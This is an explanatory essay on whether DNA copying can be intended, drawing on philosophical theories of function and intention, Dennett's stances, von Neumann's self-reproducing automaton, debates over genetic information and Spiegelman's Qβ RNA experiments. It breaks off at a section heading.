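# Can DNA copying be intended? Purpose and intention in genes and machines

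## Purpose, function, goal and intention

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), means explaining a thing by what it is for or what it aims at. Biologists often explain things this way. They say, for example, that bones exist to support the body and that the immune system fights infections so that the organism survives. Zerella points out in *Teleological Explanations* that physicists do not claim that rocks exist in order to fall. Philosophers of biology have long tried to work out what the biologists' statements mean and whether they are literally true. Their problem overlaps with one in the philosophy of action, which studies what it is for a person to do something on purpose.

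Each time a human cell prepares to divide, it copies about six billion pairs of chemical letters in its DNA, usually with a handful of mistakes at most left after repair. Someone who learns this may well ask whether the cell, the enzymes that do the copying, or the DNA itself intends the copying to happen.

A DNA molecule consists of two long strands wound round each other in a double helix. Each strand carries a sequence made up of four kinds of base: adenine, thymine, guanine and cytosine. Adenine pairs with thymine, and guanine with cytosine, because of their shapes and the bonds they form. Copying begins when an enzyme called a helicase pulls the strands apart, and each strand then serves as a template. Another enzyme lays down a short starter, because DNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds the new strand, can only lengthen an existing one. Polymerase moves along the template and joins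 loose building blocks into the new strand, adding the partner of each template base, such as a thymine opposite an adenine. The result is two double helices, each with one old strand and one new. Barring errors, both have the same sequence as the original.

### Four claims about copying

Every step of that process is ordinary chemistry, yet people readily say that polymerase is there to copy DNA, or that the cell is trying to copy it. Such remarks can mean any of four things that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

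The weakest sense in which DNA copying could have a purpose is that it has a result, since one double helix becomes two. A river also has a result, since it reaches the sea, but Zerella remarks that the river did not take its course because any water wanted to get there.

Saying that copying has a function claims more than saying that it has a result. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is what the heart is for. An account of function has to explain that difference. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) gives a usual list of requirements, under which an account should also distinguish functions from lucky usefulness, such as noses holding up glasses, and allow for parts that malfunction. One influential answer is that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past.

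A process is goal-directed when it tends towards an end state from different starting points and despite disturbances. For example, the human body keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water without the person having to think about it, whether they have just drunk a litre of water or run ten miles.

Intention is a separate concept. Zerella gives the example of a person who goes to the refrigerator to get food. The person's aim is part of the cause, so a psychologist's explanation that omitted it would be incomplete.

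A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, as the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, because antlers are structures and only activities and processes have goals. When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with artificial lamps suggest that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant. Its function is to secure something that varies with the light, which Wright thought was the oxygen supply and Okasha thinks is more likely to be escape from predators. A goal or intention can also exist without being achieved. A salmon may head for a home stream that has dried up, and the person at the refrigerator may find it empty.

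Nobody disputes that DNA is copied, and few biologists would deny that the copying machinery has a function. Neither fact settles whether anything intends the copying, because that depends on what intention is.

### What intention requires

The modern discussion of intention starts from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which introduced the subject under three heads: expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. A person may intend to make an omelette tonight, open the refrigerator intentionally, and open it with the intention of finding eggs. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has three meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the field's main task since then has been to find what unites the three uses.

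The American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed in 1963 that an intentional action is one that the agent performs for a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The person at the refrigerator wants something to eat and believes that opening the door is a way of getting it. Davidson held that even somebody who acts "for no reason" fits this account, because the phrase means only that there is no *further* reason (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Action*). He came to see intention for the future as the theory's weak point. A person can intend to make an omelette tonight without having done anything about it yet, so there is no action for the primary reason to explain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

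Some philosophers have treated intention as a combination of desires and beliefs. Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, names Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland among them. His own theory, developed in a book (Bratman 1987), treats intentions as elements of partial plans. A person who has decided to make an omelette for dinner stops considering other meals and starts thinking about eggs, and the plan organises the afternoon even though most of its details are undecided. Bratman also distinguishes what an agent intends from what the agent merely expects. A person who opens a refrigerator expects to let some cold air out but rarely intends to.

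Anscombe illustrated the difference between aiming at a state of affairs and describing one. A shopper goes round a store with a list, and a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the list and basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. An intention is like the shopper's list because the world has to come to match it.

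These theories disagree about whether an intention is a state of its own or a compound of others. They agree well enough on what must be present for a test that works on a person, an enzyme or a machine:

1. **Outcome.** Does the system itself represent the outcome, as something to bring about? It must be able to do so before the outcome exists, and even if the outcome never comes. A representation in the head of a designer or an onlooker does not count.
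2. **Means.** Does the system represent some way of getting from the present situation to that outcome?
3. **Guidance.** Do the representations of outcome and means together produce and steer the behaviour, so that a change in either would change what the system does?

The person at the refrigerator meets all three criteria. If she learns that the food is in the cupboard, she will go there instead, and if she stops being hungry, she will sit down again. The knee-jerk reflex meets none of these criteria.

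The test does not require consciousness. Okasha notes that cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to subsystems of the brain of which the owner is unaware. Nor does the test require language. Davidson argued in 1982, on largely a priori grounds, that a creature without language can have no beliefs or desires, but few scientists who study animal behaviour accept this. Dennis Bray, by contrast, credits single cells with "knowledge" of their surroundings. A dispute with Bray would mostly be about the outcome and means questions, and about how much a state inside a cell has to do before it counts as representing anything.

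Animals cannot explain their reasons for acting, but experimenters can change those reasons and see how the animals respond. Okasha describes two criteria proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The first concerns whether the outcome matters to the behaviour. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to stop valuing the food. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. The second concerns whether the animal has any grasp of the means. The experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, and the animal must be able to learn the new connection. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Okasha, like several earlier critics, finds the second too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn every new arrangement of cause and effect.

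Impressive behaviour alone is weak evidence of planning. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way, and they seem to scan the ground before setting out. Experiments indicate that the spider follows a rule of thumb, turning one way or the other depending on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. As far as anyone can tell, it reaches its prey without representing the route.

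### Intention, intentionality and intensionality

*Intentionality*, a technical term easily confused with "intention", is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, a fear of dogs is about dogs, and a map of Leeds is about Leeds, but none of these is an intention. Anything that has an intention has a state that is about the intended outcome, but many things are about something without aiming at anything. A map is about a place because of the people who make and read it, so being about something does not by itself mean that an object has a mind.

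A statement is *intensional*, with an s, if replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing can change whether the statement is true. The standard example comes from Bertrand Russell's essay "On Denoting" (1905). Walter Scott published his novel *Waverley* anonymously, and George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Replacing "the author of *Waverley*" with "Scott" turns this into the claim that George IV wished to know whether Scott was Scott, which he presumably did not. The statement "the author of *Waverley* was born in Edinburgh" is not intensional, because it stays true under every correct name for Scott.

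Like the statement about the king's curiosity, a statement about intention can be true or false depending on how its object is described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. The man does one thing, which is intentional as turning on the light but unintentional as warning the prowler. Similarly, if a DNA strand contains a harmful mutation, whatever copies the strand also copies the mutation, but an agent who intended to copy the strand need not have intended to copy the mutation. Anyone who attributes an intention to a cell or an enzyme therefore needs to say under which description it intends what it does.

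Intensionality is only a symptom, though, and claims about necessity can also produce it, without involving anyone's state of mind. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven.

### Darwin and "teleonomy"

For most of the history of biology, people explained what a wing is for by the intention of its creator. The clergyman William Paley argued in 1802 that living things have the structures they do because a benevolent Creator designed them for certain ends. Darwin's theory of natural selection explained the same structures differently. Organisms vary, some variations help their bearers survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. As the biologist Francisco Ayala put it, this brought the problem of design in nature fully into natural science. It also meant that a wing could be for flying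 without anyone having intended it.

Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had got rid of teleology or rescued it, and the dispute continues. Many biologists in the following century distrusted the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four grounds for this distrust given by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr: teleological language seemed to bring in a special life-force, imply that future events cause present ones, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that had none. But biologists could hardly manage without it. A turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs, and a description without the "in order to" omits something a biologist wants to explain.

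In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh, who studied biological clocks, coined "teleonomic" for end-directed systems of this kind. A biologist could use the word to acknowledge that the turtle's behaviour has an end without suggesting that this future result causes the turtle to climb the beach.

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, gave "teleonomic" a stricter meaning. He used "teleomatic" for processes that come to an end simply by following natural laws, such as the fall of a stone or the cooling of a piece of iron. If a stone falls from a mountain and kills someone, he argued, no one should conclude that it was programmed to kill. A teleonomic process is directed by a program, meaning coded information that was shaped by natural selection, exists before the process begins and controls its course towards an end. Because the goal is already in the program, the explanation doesn't require the future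 to cause the present. Some programs are closed, with all the instructions in the DNA. Others are open to experience, as when a gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns which object to follow. DNA copying seems to be teleonomic by this definition, and the instructions for building the copying enzymes are in the DNA that those enzymes copy.

A process guided by a program, such as an embryo's growth, is teleonomic but not necessarily intentional. Mayr avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when explaining such processes in animals and plants because he thought these words implied human psychology. According to Okasha, he reserved "purposive behavior" for cases in which an animal has a mental representation of a goal and acts to attain it, and he thought such cases were common among mammals and birds. A jay that waits until no other bird is watching before it hides its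 food may be behaving purposively.

The idea of a genetic program has not held up well. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected early on that it is too broad, since it covers even the knee-jerk reflex. Mayr replied that some reflexes, like the blink that protects the eye, are teleonomic, while the knee jerk may be an incidental property of certain nerves. Nagel also complained that nobody can observe the program. Okasha rightly finds this unpersuasive, because what makes a process goal-directed need not be what people use to recognise it. The more damaging objection comes from developmental genetics. Which genes a cell uses, and when, often depends on conditions in and around the cell, so the genome reacts to events as much as it directs them. Mayr's open programs do not help much, since on his account the program still has to start the process. Okasha concludes that the genetic program is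 at best a metaphor.

He would replace it with an inner representation of the end state. This fits deliberate human action well but is hard to apply to embryos, because it would require genes to represent the adult body. If no such common mechanism is found, Okasha thinks biologists should consider the possibility that people project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that humans, from an early age, tend to see purpose where there is none.

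### Dennett's three stances

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier papers, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies an observer can use to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* uses the system's material make-up and the laws of nature. One who takes the *design stance* ignores most of the physics and assumes that the system will do what it is for, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. One who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

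A chess computer's next move can be predicted from all three stances. An engineer could in principle calculate it from the voltages in the circuits, and a programmer could work it out from the code. A human opponent assumes that the machine wants to win and knows the rules, and expects the best move it can find. Each method takes far less work than the one before but adds a risk. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine is broken, and one from the intentional stance fails if the machine plays badly.

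The physical stance lets us predict DNA polymerase's reaction rates, and the design stance lets us predict that the enzyme will add the matching base. Saying that the enzyme also wants an accurate copy and knows which base fits seems to add no further predictions.

Dennett argues, more contentiously, that no sharp line divides systems that really have beliefs and desires from systems that only behave as if they did. On this view, the useful question is how much the intentional stance helps. Okasha grants that there may well be no sharp line, since most biological properties come in degrees, but replies that there can still be clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary. He adds that even if having intentions really differed from behaving in every respect as if one had them, no experiment on behaviour could detect the difference.

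Evolutionary biologists also use the stance in a way that can cause confusion. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may explain that the workers want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for such a desire to cause what it does. The bee responds to its hormones. The biologist is using "want" to describe the advantage that led selection to favour egg-eating in the bee's ancestors.

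## The photocopier and the DNA strand

An office worker needs ten copies of the meeting minutes. She lays the page face down on a photocopier's glass and presses a button. In the classic design, a lamp lights the page, and the white areas reflect the light onto an electrically charged drum. Light removes the charge, so the drum stays charged only where the page was dark. Black powder sticks to those areas, the drum rolls the powder onto a fresh sheet, and heat melts it into the paper.

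Only the worker, not the photocopier or the page, intends the copies. She has them in mind before they exist, knows that pressing the button will produce them, and won't press it if a colleague tells her that nobody needs the minutes. The photocopier's purpose is to copy, because people designed and bought it for that, but it doesn't represent any outcome and would also make ten copies of a blank sheet. The page only lies on the glass while its ink absorbs light.

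In a dividing cell, the DNA strand corresponds to the page, and enzymes, chiefly DNA polymerase, correspond to the photocopier. The cell as a whole is most like the office worker, because it controls when copying starts. Many cells begin only after growth signals arrive from outside, and they delay copying while their DNA is damaged. But a biologist can explain each start and each delay by proteins that switch one another on and off, and nothing in that explanation represents the finished copy the way the worker's idea of ten sets of minutes does.

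The comparison fails in two ways. A photocopier leaves the original whole, but when a cell copies its DNA, each new double helix gets one old strand, so nobody could say which of them was the original. DNA also contains the sequences from which the cell builds helicase, polymerase and the other copying enzymes, as if a page of minutes contained the complete plans of the photocopier. This second difference matters more, and anyone who wants to say that DNA copies itself will point to it.

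### Lewontin's objection and Hull's reply

The geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the idea of a self-copying molecule in "The Dream of the Human Genome", a 1992 essay in The New York Review of Books about the project to sequence all human DNA. He called DNA a dead molecule, among the least reactive in the living world, which is why laboratories can recover it from mummies and old bloodstains. He answered the common claim that DNA makes proteins by saying that proteins make DNA. He granted that the new DNA is a copy and that the old strands are its templates. But he pointed out that copying a photograph also involves a complementary stage, the negative, and that "we do not describe the Eastman Kodak factory as a place of self-reproduction".

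This seems to start a regress, because the cell needs proteins to make the proteins that make DNA. Lewontin thought the regress arises only for people who suppose parents pass on nothing but genes. An egg contains a complete apparatus of production before any sperm reaches it. In his view, no molecule in a living thing reproduces itself, and only a whole cell may have all the machinery needed to reproduce. He added that even a whole organism can't reproduce alone.

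He also had a theory about why biologists credit DNA with so much. They begin by calling it a bearer of information, which he accepted, but then go on to call it a blueprint, a plan, a master plan and a master molecule. He thought this reflected an old prejudice that ranks planners above assembly-line workers. His observation about the shift in terms is useful even if one doubts his social explanation for it. A plan usually belongs to somebody who intends something, while a bearer of information need not intend anything, so changing the term can imply an intention that no experiment has found.

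In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication* (2001), the philosopher of biology David Hull defended the usual way of speaking, in which genes replicate themselves. He wrote that some critics take biologists to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start replicating by itself, but that nobody has ever held this view. Genes replicate themselves only with the help of very complicated machinery. The 2022 revision of a successor entry, *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), names Lewontin among these critics.

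Hull successfully answers the point about the glass slide, but Lewontin's essay does not depend on it. Lewontin quotes the biologist Christopher Wills, who wrote that DNA "cannot make copies of itself unassisted", and objects even to that, because it implies that DNA does make copies with assistance. Lewontin held that DNA makes nothing. Hull comes close to conceding this. He says that people who use a Xerox machine are interested in the text on the sheets and not in how the machine works, "even if it does all the work". If the machine does all the work, then "genes replicate themselves" is a figure of speech, and the two men agree about the chemistry.

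Lewontin did overstate how inert DNA is. The philosopher Ulrich Stegmann, in *Genetic Information as Instructional Content* (2005), describes the bases of a template as chemically active because they attract the incoming building blocks and bond with them. The strand therefore takes part in the reaction, but the ink on the minutes also takes part in photocopying, and nobody credits the ink with making the copy.

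### What counts as a replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins wanted a term wider than "gene" for whatever natural selection preserves, and in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he introduced "replicator". He later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The thing copied need not do anything, so the minutes on the photocopier glass are a replicator too. Dawkins added that replicators do well if they last long and are copied often and accurately. By lasting long he meant that the sequence survives through its line of copies, since any particular molecule soon breaks down.

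According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that build copies of themselves, Dawkins also called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied and passive if it does not. Even an active replicator need not do any copying. If the minutes record a scandal, people will copy them more often than dull ones, so the wording of the page influences its chances of being copied. A gene that helps a body survive is active in the same way, whether or not genes behave like agents.

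Dawkins was not consistent about this. In an attack on the biologist E. O. Wilson, he wrote that genes, alone among the units of life, "make exact copies of themselves". Chemistry World's *Why Richard Dawkins' The selfish gene is only part of the story* objects that nobody has ever seen a gene do this. Cells copy the whole genome, and enzymes do the copying. In the chemists' stricter usage, a replicator must help produce its own copies, since otherwise a photocopied document would count. Dawkins's definition does include the document, so this part of the disagreement is about what "replicator" means.

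Some molecules meet the stricter standard. In 1990 the chemist Julius Rebek and his coworkers described a synthetic molecule that acts as a template for its own formation. It binds the smaller pieces it is made of and holds them in place until they join into another molecule like itself. In 1994 two groups reported that very short strands of DNA can also produce copies if a chemist cycles them through changing conditions. Lewontin's statement that DNA has no power to reproduce itself therefore needs an exception for these short strands. The exception doesn't cover genes, because a typical gene is much longer, about 10,000 bases by Lewontin's estimate, and needs enzymes to be copied.

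Rebek's molecule is about as close as chemistry comes to literal self-copying, but it doesn't intend to copy itself. The pieces join because they fit the template, and nothing in the template represents a second molecule as something to bring about. Copying therefore doesn't require intention. Nor is intention enough to produce copies, since the office worker who intends to make them still needs a machine.

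Dawkins once wrote that all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA, whereas "DNA itself just is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, arguing that the structure of DNA is itself adapted to replication. If that is right, DNA has a function that the minutes lack, though that function is still to serve as a good template.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The page with the photocopier's plans raises the question of whether a machine can build a complete copy of itself, plans included. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this question in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The difficulty is that if the machine works from a description of itself, and that description is part of the machine, then the description apparently has to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

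Von Neumann's answer was to use the same description in two different ways. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner went through the scheme in interviews recorded for Web of Stories. The machine has a constructor, A, which can build any machine whose description it receives on a tape. It has a copier, B, which can duplicate any tape. A controller, C, operates the other two. The tape, I, describes A, B and C but does not describe itself. Reproduction then goes as follows:

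1. C feeds the tape to A, which reads it as instructions and builds a new A, B and C.
2. C feeds the same tape to B, which duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting the marks.
3. C puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and releases it.

The offspring has everything the parent had, so it can reproduce in the same way. As Brenner reports, von Neumann pointed out that this involves no vicious circle. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine copies it instead of constructing it. Without the copier, the machine could produce one generation of offspring, but they would have no tape and could not reproduce. A machine that had a copier but no constructor would produce only tapes, just as a photocopier given its own plans produces only more copies of the plans.

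Von Neumann later worked out the constructor as a pattern of squares on a grid, where each square changes state according to fixed rules. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) describes how the constructor reads the tape, assembles the new pattern in an inactive state and then starts it with a signal. Each rule applies only to a small neighbourhood of squares, so the process requires no overseer who knows what the result should be.

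Von Neumann gave his lecture before anyone knew the structure of DNA. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* calls the parallel with living cells all the more remarkable for that, and matches the two uses of the tape to ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and to polymerases. The full comparison runs like this:

| Part of the automaton | What it does | Counterpart in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Tape (I) | Carries the description | DNA |
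| Constructor (A) | Reads the description and builds from it | Enzymes that transcribe DNA into RNA, and ribosomes that build proteins from the RNA |
| Copier (B) | Duplicates the description without reading it | DNA polymerase and the enzymes that work with it |
| Controller (C) | Puts the steps in order, gives the new machine its tape and separates it | No single part; proteins that time copying and division, and fibres that pull the two sets of DNA apart |

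In the passage that Brenner reads out, von Neumann himself remarks that the tape does roughly the work of a gene and that the copier performs "the fundamental act of reproduction".

The match is loose in places. A cell grows, copies its DNA and splits, rather than building an empty cell next to itself and then installing the DNA. Each daughter takes a share of the existing ribosomes and membranes, so much of the machinery arrives ready-made, as in Lewontin's point about the egg. Von Neumann's constructor is also far more versatile than anything in a cell, where a ribosome builds only proteins. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a comment that calls such universality "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to reproduce.

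Despite these differences, the description is still used in two ways, which explains why offspring inherit changes to the description but not damage to the body. If an arm of the automaton gets bent, its offspring will still have a straight one, because the tape has no record of the accident. A changed mark on the tape, however, shows up in both the offspring and the offspring's tape. *The Concept of Information in Biology*, by the British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith (2000), compares the one-way transfer of information from DNA to protein with a CD player, which turns a disc into sound but cannot turn sound into a disc.

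The automaton also shows that little follows from the fact that DNA specifies its own copying enzymes. Suppose the part of the tape that describes the copier contains an error. The existing copier will still duplicate the tape accurately, because it does not use its own description while copying, but the next generation's copier will jam. Similarly, the polymerase copying a strand of DNA existed before that round of copying began. The sequence that specifies polymerase strongly affects whether the lineage continues, so natural selection can act on it, but during copying it serves only as a template, like the rest of the strand.

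### Whether genes carry meaning

DNA might still meet part of the test for intention. If a sequence of bases literally contains instructions, then something in the cell may represent the means of making a copy, and perhaps even the copy. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether DNA contains instructions in this literal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* reports no consensus, with some authors seeing talk of information as a crucial advance and others seeing nearly all of it as a serious error.

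Genes uncontroversially carry information in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, which measures a channel's capacity by the number of different messages that could be sent through it. For symbols with probabilities *p*, the information per symbol is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits. If the four DNA bases are equally likely, each *p* is ¼ and each base carries 2 bits. The three billion letters of a human genome then carry about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, though the real figure is slightly lower because the bases are not equally common or independent. A random string of the same length would contain at least as much information by this measure, so the measure cannot show that a gene is about anything.

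Maynard Smith thought that genes carry information in a stronger sense. People can predict rain from a black cloud or from a weather forecast, but only the forecast has its form because of what it conveys. He argued that genes are like the forecast, since a stretch of DNA has its present sequence because the protein it specifies helped earlier organisms to survive. He called this property "intentionality", meaning aboutness, and compared natural selection to a person who puts a sentence into Morse code.

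Maynard Smith drew an analogy with Fox and Geese, a board game in which four geese try to corner a fox. An engineer writes some rules for the geese, stores the rules' settings as a string of ones and zeros, lets random strings play against a good fox, and breeds from the winners with occasional mutations. Eventually one string beats every fox. If the engineer had written that string directly, everyone would agree that it contained instructions. Nobody could tell an evolved string from a written one by examining the string and its moves, so Maynard Smith concluded that the evolved string contains instructions too. But by his own account, a forecast differs from a cloud because of its history, so the similarity between the two strings cannot settle which histories confer meaning.

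Maynard Smith's better evidence is that much of molecular biology is arbitrary, as words are. The triplet CAC specifies the amino acid histidine, but no law of chemistry prevents a cell from using it for glycine. In 1995, biologists took a mouse gene involved in making eyes and activated it in the developing leg of a fruit fly. A fly's eye grew on the leg. Maynard Smith describes the gene as signalling "make an eye here", which works only because the fly's other genes have evolved to respond to it. Even on this generous view, ordinary enzymes such as DNA polymerase carry no information, because their effects depend on chemistry and not on an evolved receiver.

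The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Genetic Information*, objected that Maynard Smith's notion applies equally well to many influences on development that are not genes. Stegmann makes a similar objection to all accounts that derive meaning from selection alone, because they imply that legs contain information about walking. Requiring an evolved receiver rules out legs, but it also means that the account never relied on past selection alone.

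Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000), in a reply to Maynard Smith, agreed that philosophers should examine such language closely, but his own position allows much less of it. As Stegmann explains it, coding requires the template and the product to belong to different chemical classes, so that a rule has to connect them. The step from bases to amino acids meets this requirement. Godfrey-Smith then imagines a world in which proteins are templates for proteins. Twenty kinds of connector molecule, each with two similar ends, match every amino acid in the old chain to another of the same kind in the new one. That world would have heredity but no code. Real DNA copying is similar, because the template and the product are both DNA. By this standard, the bases code for amino acids when a cell makes protein, but they don't code for anything when polymerase copies them. In Nautilus' *Is DNA the Language of the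 Book of Life?* he goes further and denies that genes carry any semantic information, since they did not originate in an act of communication.

Stegmann thinks this restriction gets the central case wrong, because it implies that heredity does not involve information. Starting from recipes and computer programs, he proposes that something is an instruction if it specifies in advance which operations, in which order, would yield the product. A DNA template does this. Of the four possible pairing reactions at each position, the base there allows only one. The sequence of bases fixes the order of the reactions and is complete before the first building block arrives. He contrasts this with the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to extract energy from food, in which each product becomes the raw material for the next step and no molecule specifies the order beforehand.

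On this account instructions need no purpose. If somebody arranged the steps of a cake recipe at random, a cook who followed them would produce an inedible lump, but the lump would still result from following instructions. Errors need no purpose either. A wrongly paired base is wrong by comparison with the template, and would be so even if mismatches outnumbered matches. (Proofreading, in which an enzyme removes such bases, raises further questions about what the enzyme is for.)

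Stegmann has identified something that templates and recipes share, but it is a minimal kind of meaning. The minutes on the photocopier seem to have it too, since each dark or light spot on the page determines in advance whether powder will land on the matching spot of the copy. A sheet of random blots would instruct the machine just as well. He also observes that a recipe for apple pie is about how to bake the pie, not about the pie itself. Even if he is right about all this, DNA would contain a specification of means but no representation of the finished copy as an outcome to achieve. Like a recipe book, it would contain instructions without trying to carry them out.

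DNA can be copied whichever of these views is right. In the polymerase chain reaction, a standard laboratory technique, a technician puts some DNA into a tube with building blocks, short starters and a polymerase that originally came from a hot-spring bacterium. Heat separates the strands, cooling lets the starters attach, and the enzyme builds the new strands. Thirty perfect rounds of doubling would turn one molecule into about a billion. The bacterial enzyme readily copies human DNA, whether it is a working gene, a gene ruined by mutation or a stretch that specifies no protein. The tube contains no ribosomes, so nothing in it could use the DNA to make a protein. On Maynard Smith's view, the technician has still copied a message, rather than just a molecule as Godfrey-Smith's view implies.

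## RNA in a test tube and programs that begin to copy themselves

A technician who runs a polymerase chain reaction wants the DNA at the end to match the DNA at the start. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues at the University of Illinois also copied a molecule in test tubes, but for much longer, and they let it change. They began with the genes of a working virus and ended with a molecule that did nothing except get copied. Their experiment helps us think about when copying begins to have a purpose.

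### The Qβ experiment

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and an infected bacterium makes an enzyme, Qβ replicase, that copies this RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, mixed the purified enzyme with the four building blocks of RNA and a little RNA from the virus. After 20 minutes of copying, they moved less than a tenth of the mixture to a fresh tube, which held new enzyme and building blocks but no RNA. They made 74 transfers, cutting the copying time to 15 minutes, then 10, then 7 and finally 5, so that the RNA molecules completed earliest had the best chance of reaching the next tube.

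After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer infect bacteria, and by the 74th it had lost 83 per cent of its original length. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) gave the lengths as about 3,600 building blocks at the start and 550 at the end. *Viruses and Evolution* gives the modern figure for the virus as 4,217 and the length of the end product as 218. The figure of 218 doesn't fit the 1967 measurements by Mills and his colleagues, who found a molecular weight of about 170,000, which is enough for some 500 building blocks.

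With the short RNA as template, the replicase joined building blocks 2.6 times as fast as with the viral RNA. Each short molecule also needed only 17 per cent as many building blocks, so the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. Random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete the copying process, so being short was not enough. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost the virus's genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

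The experimenters wrote that they wanted to see what would happen if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply". Nobody made any demand on the molecules. The experimenters wanted fast copying, so they supplied fresh enzyme and kept shortening the intervals. The RNA changed for a separate reason. Copying errors sometimes left out part of the template, and the shorter molecules took less time to copy, so there were more of them in the drop that went into the next tube. A scientist who hoped to preserve the virus but followed the same timetable would have lost it too.

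The difference is even clearer in the later work. Levisohn and Spiegelman ran the reaction with very little of one building block, without knowing what change would let a molecule be copied faster under that shortage. They eventually isolated a variant that doubled in 1.16 minutes under these conditions, while an earlier variant took 1.81. The new variant was no shorter, and it didn't contain measurably less of the scarce building block. It also did better when any of the other three building blocks was scarce, which nobody had selected for.

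### Two accounts of what a part is for

Is the recognition sequence in the shortened RNA *for* binding the enzyme? The philosopher Larry Wright, whose plankton appeared earlier, proposed in 1973 that the function of X is to do Z when two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

*Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which remove water and which the manufacturer put on the car for that reason. But Wright's conditions are too broad. In Christopher Boorse's counterexample, a scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, yet nobody would say that the leak is for releasing gas.

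Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of selection. According to Roloff's *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023), Millikan's 1984 version defines a trait's functions as the effects for which selection favoured the trait's ancestors. Neander developed the idea for biology, where the selection is natural selection. Ratti and Germain's *A Relic of Design* states that, on the resulting account, a trait T has the function F if and only if selection favoured and maintained T because T does F. The leak has no function on this account because it has no ancestors that selection could have favoured.

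The recognition sequence does have ancestors. It is present after 74 transfers because earlier copies of it bound the enzyme, while molecules that lost it left no descendants. On the selected-effects account, its function is therefore to bind the replicase. It also absorbs ultraviolet light, which the experimenters used to find the RNA in their gels, but that effect had no influence on which molecules survived. (Effects that always occur together are harder to separate.)

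On this account, we can also say when a new function begins. A feature acquires a function when its effect on copying explains why the feature is still around, so copying alone isn't enough. The first molecule to lose a stretch of the virus's genes was short by accident, so its shortness had no function. A few transfers later, most of the RNA in the tube was short because short molecules take less time to copy, so by then shortness had a function.

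In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins gave a different account, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. If the capacity is the mixture's ability to make RNA, the recognition sequence contributes by holding the enzyme to the template. The sequence therefore has the same function under Cummins's causal-role account as under the selected-effects account, but the causal-role account doesn't depend on the past.

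The two accounts give different answers when we consider a different capacity. Mills and his colleagues noticed that the short RNA binds the replicase tightly but can't make a virus, and suggested that it might block infections by keeping the enzyme occupied. If a doctor treated an infected cell this way, occupying the enzyme would be a causal-role function of the sequence, relative to the cell's ability to resist the virus. It would not be a selected-effects function, because stopping a virus never caused any RNA in those tubes to be copied more often. Cummins's functions do depend on which capacity the investigator chooses to explain, as critics complain, but which parts contribute to that capacity, and how, is a matter of fact.

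### Whether a part can malfunction

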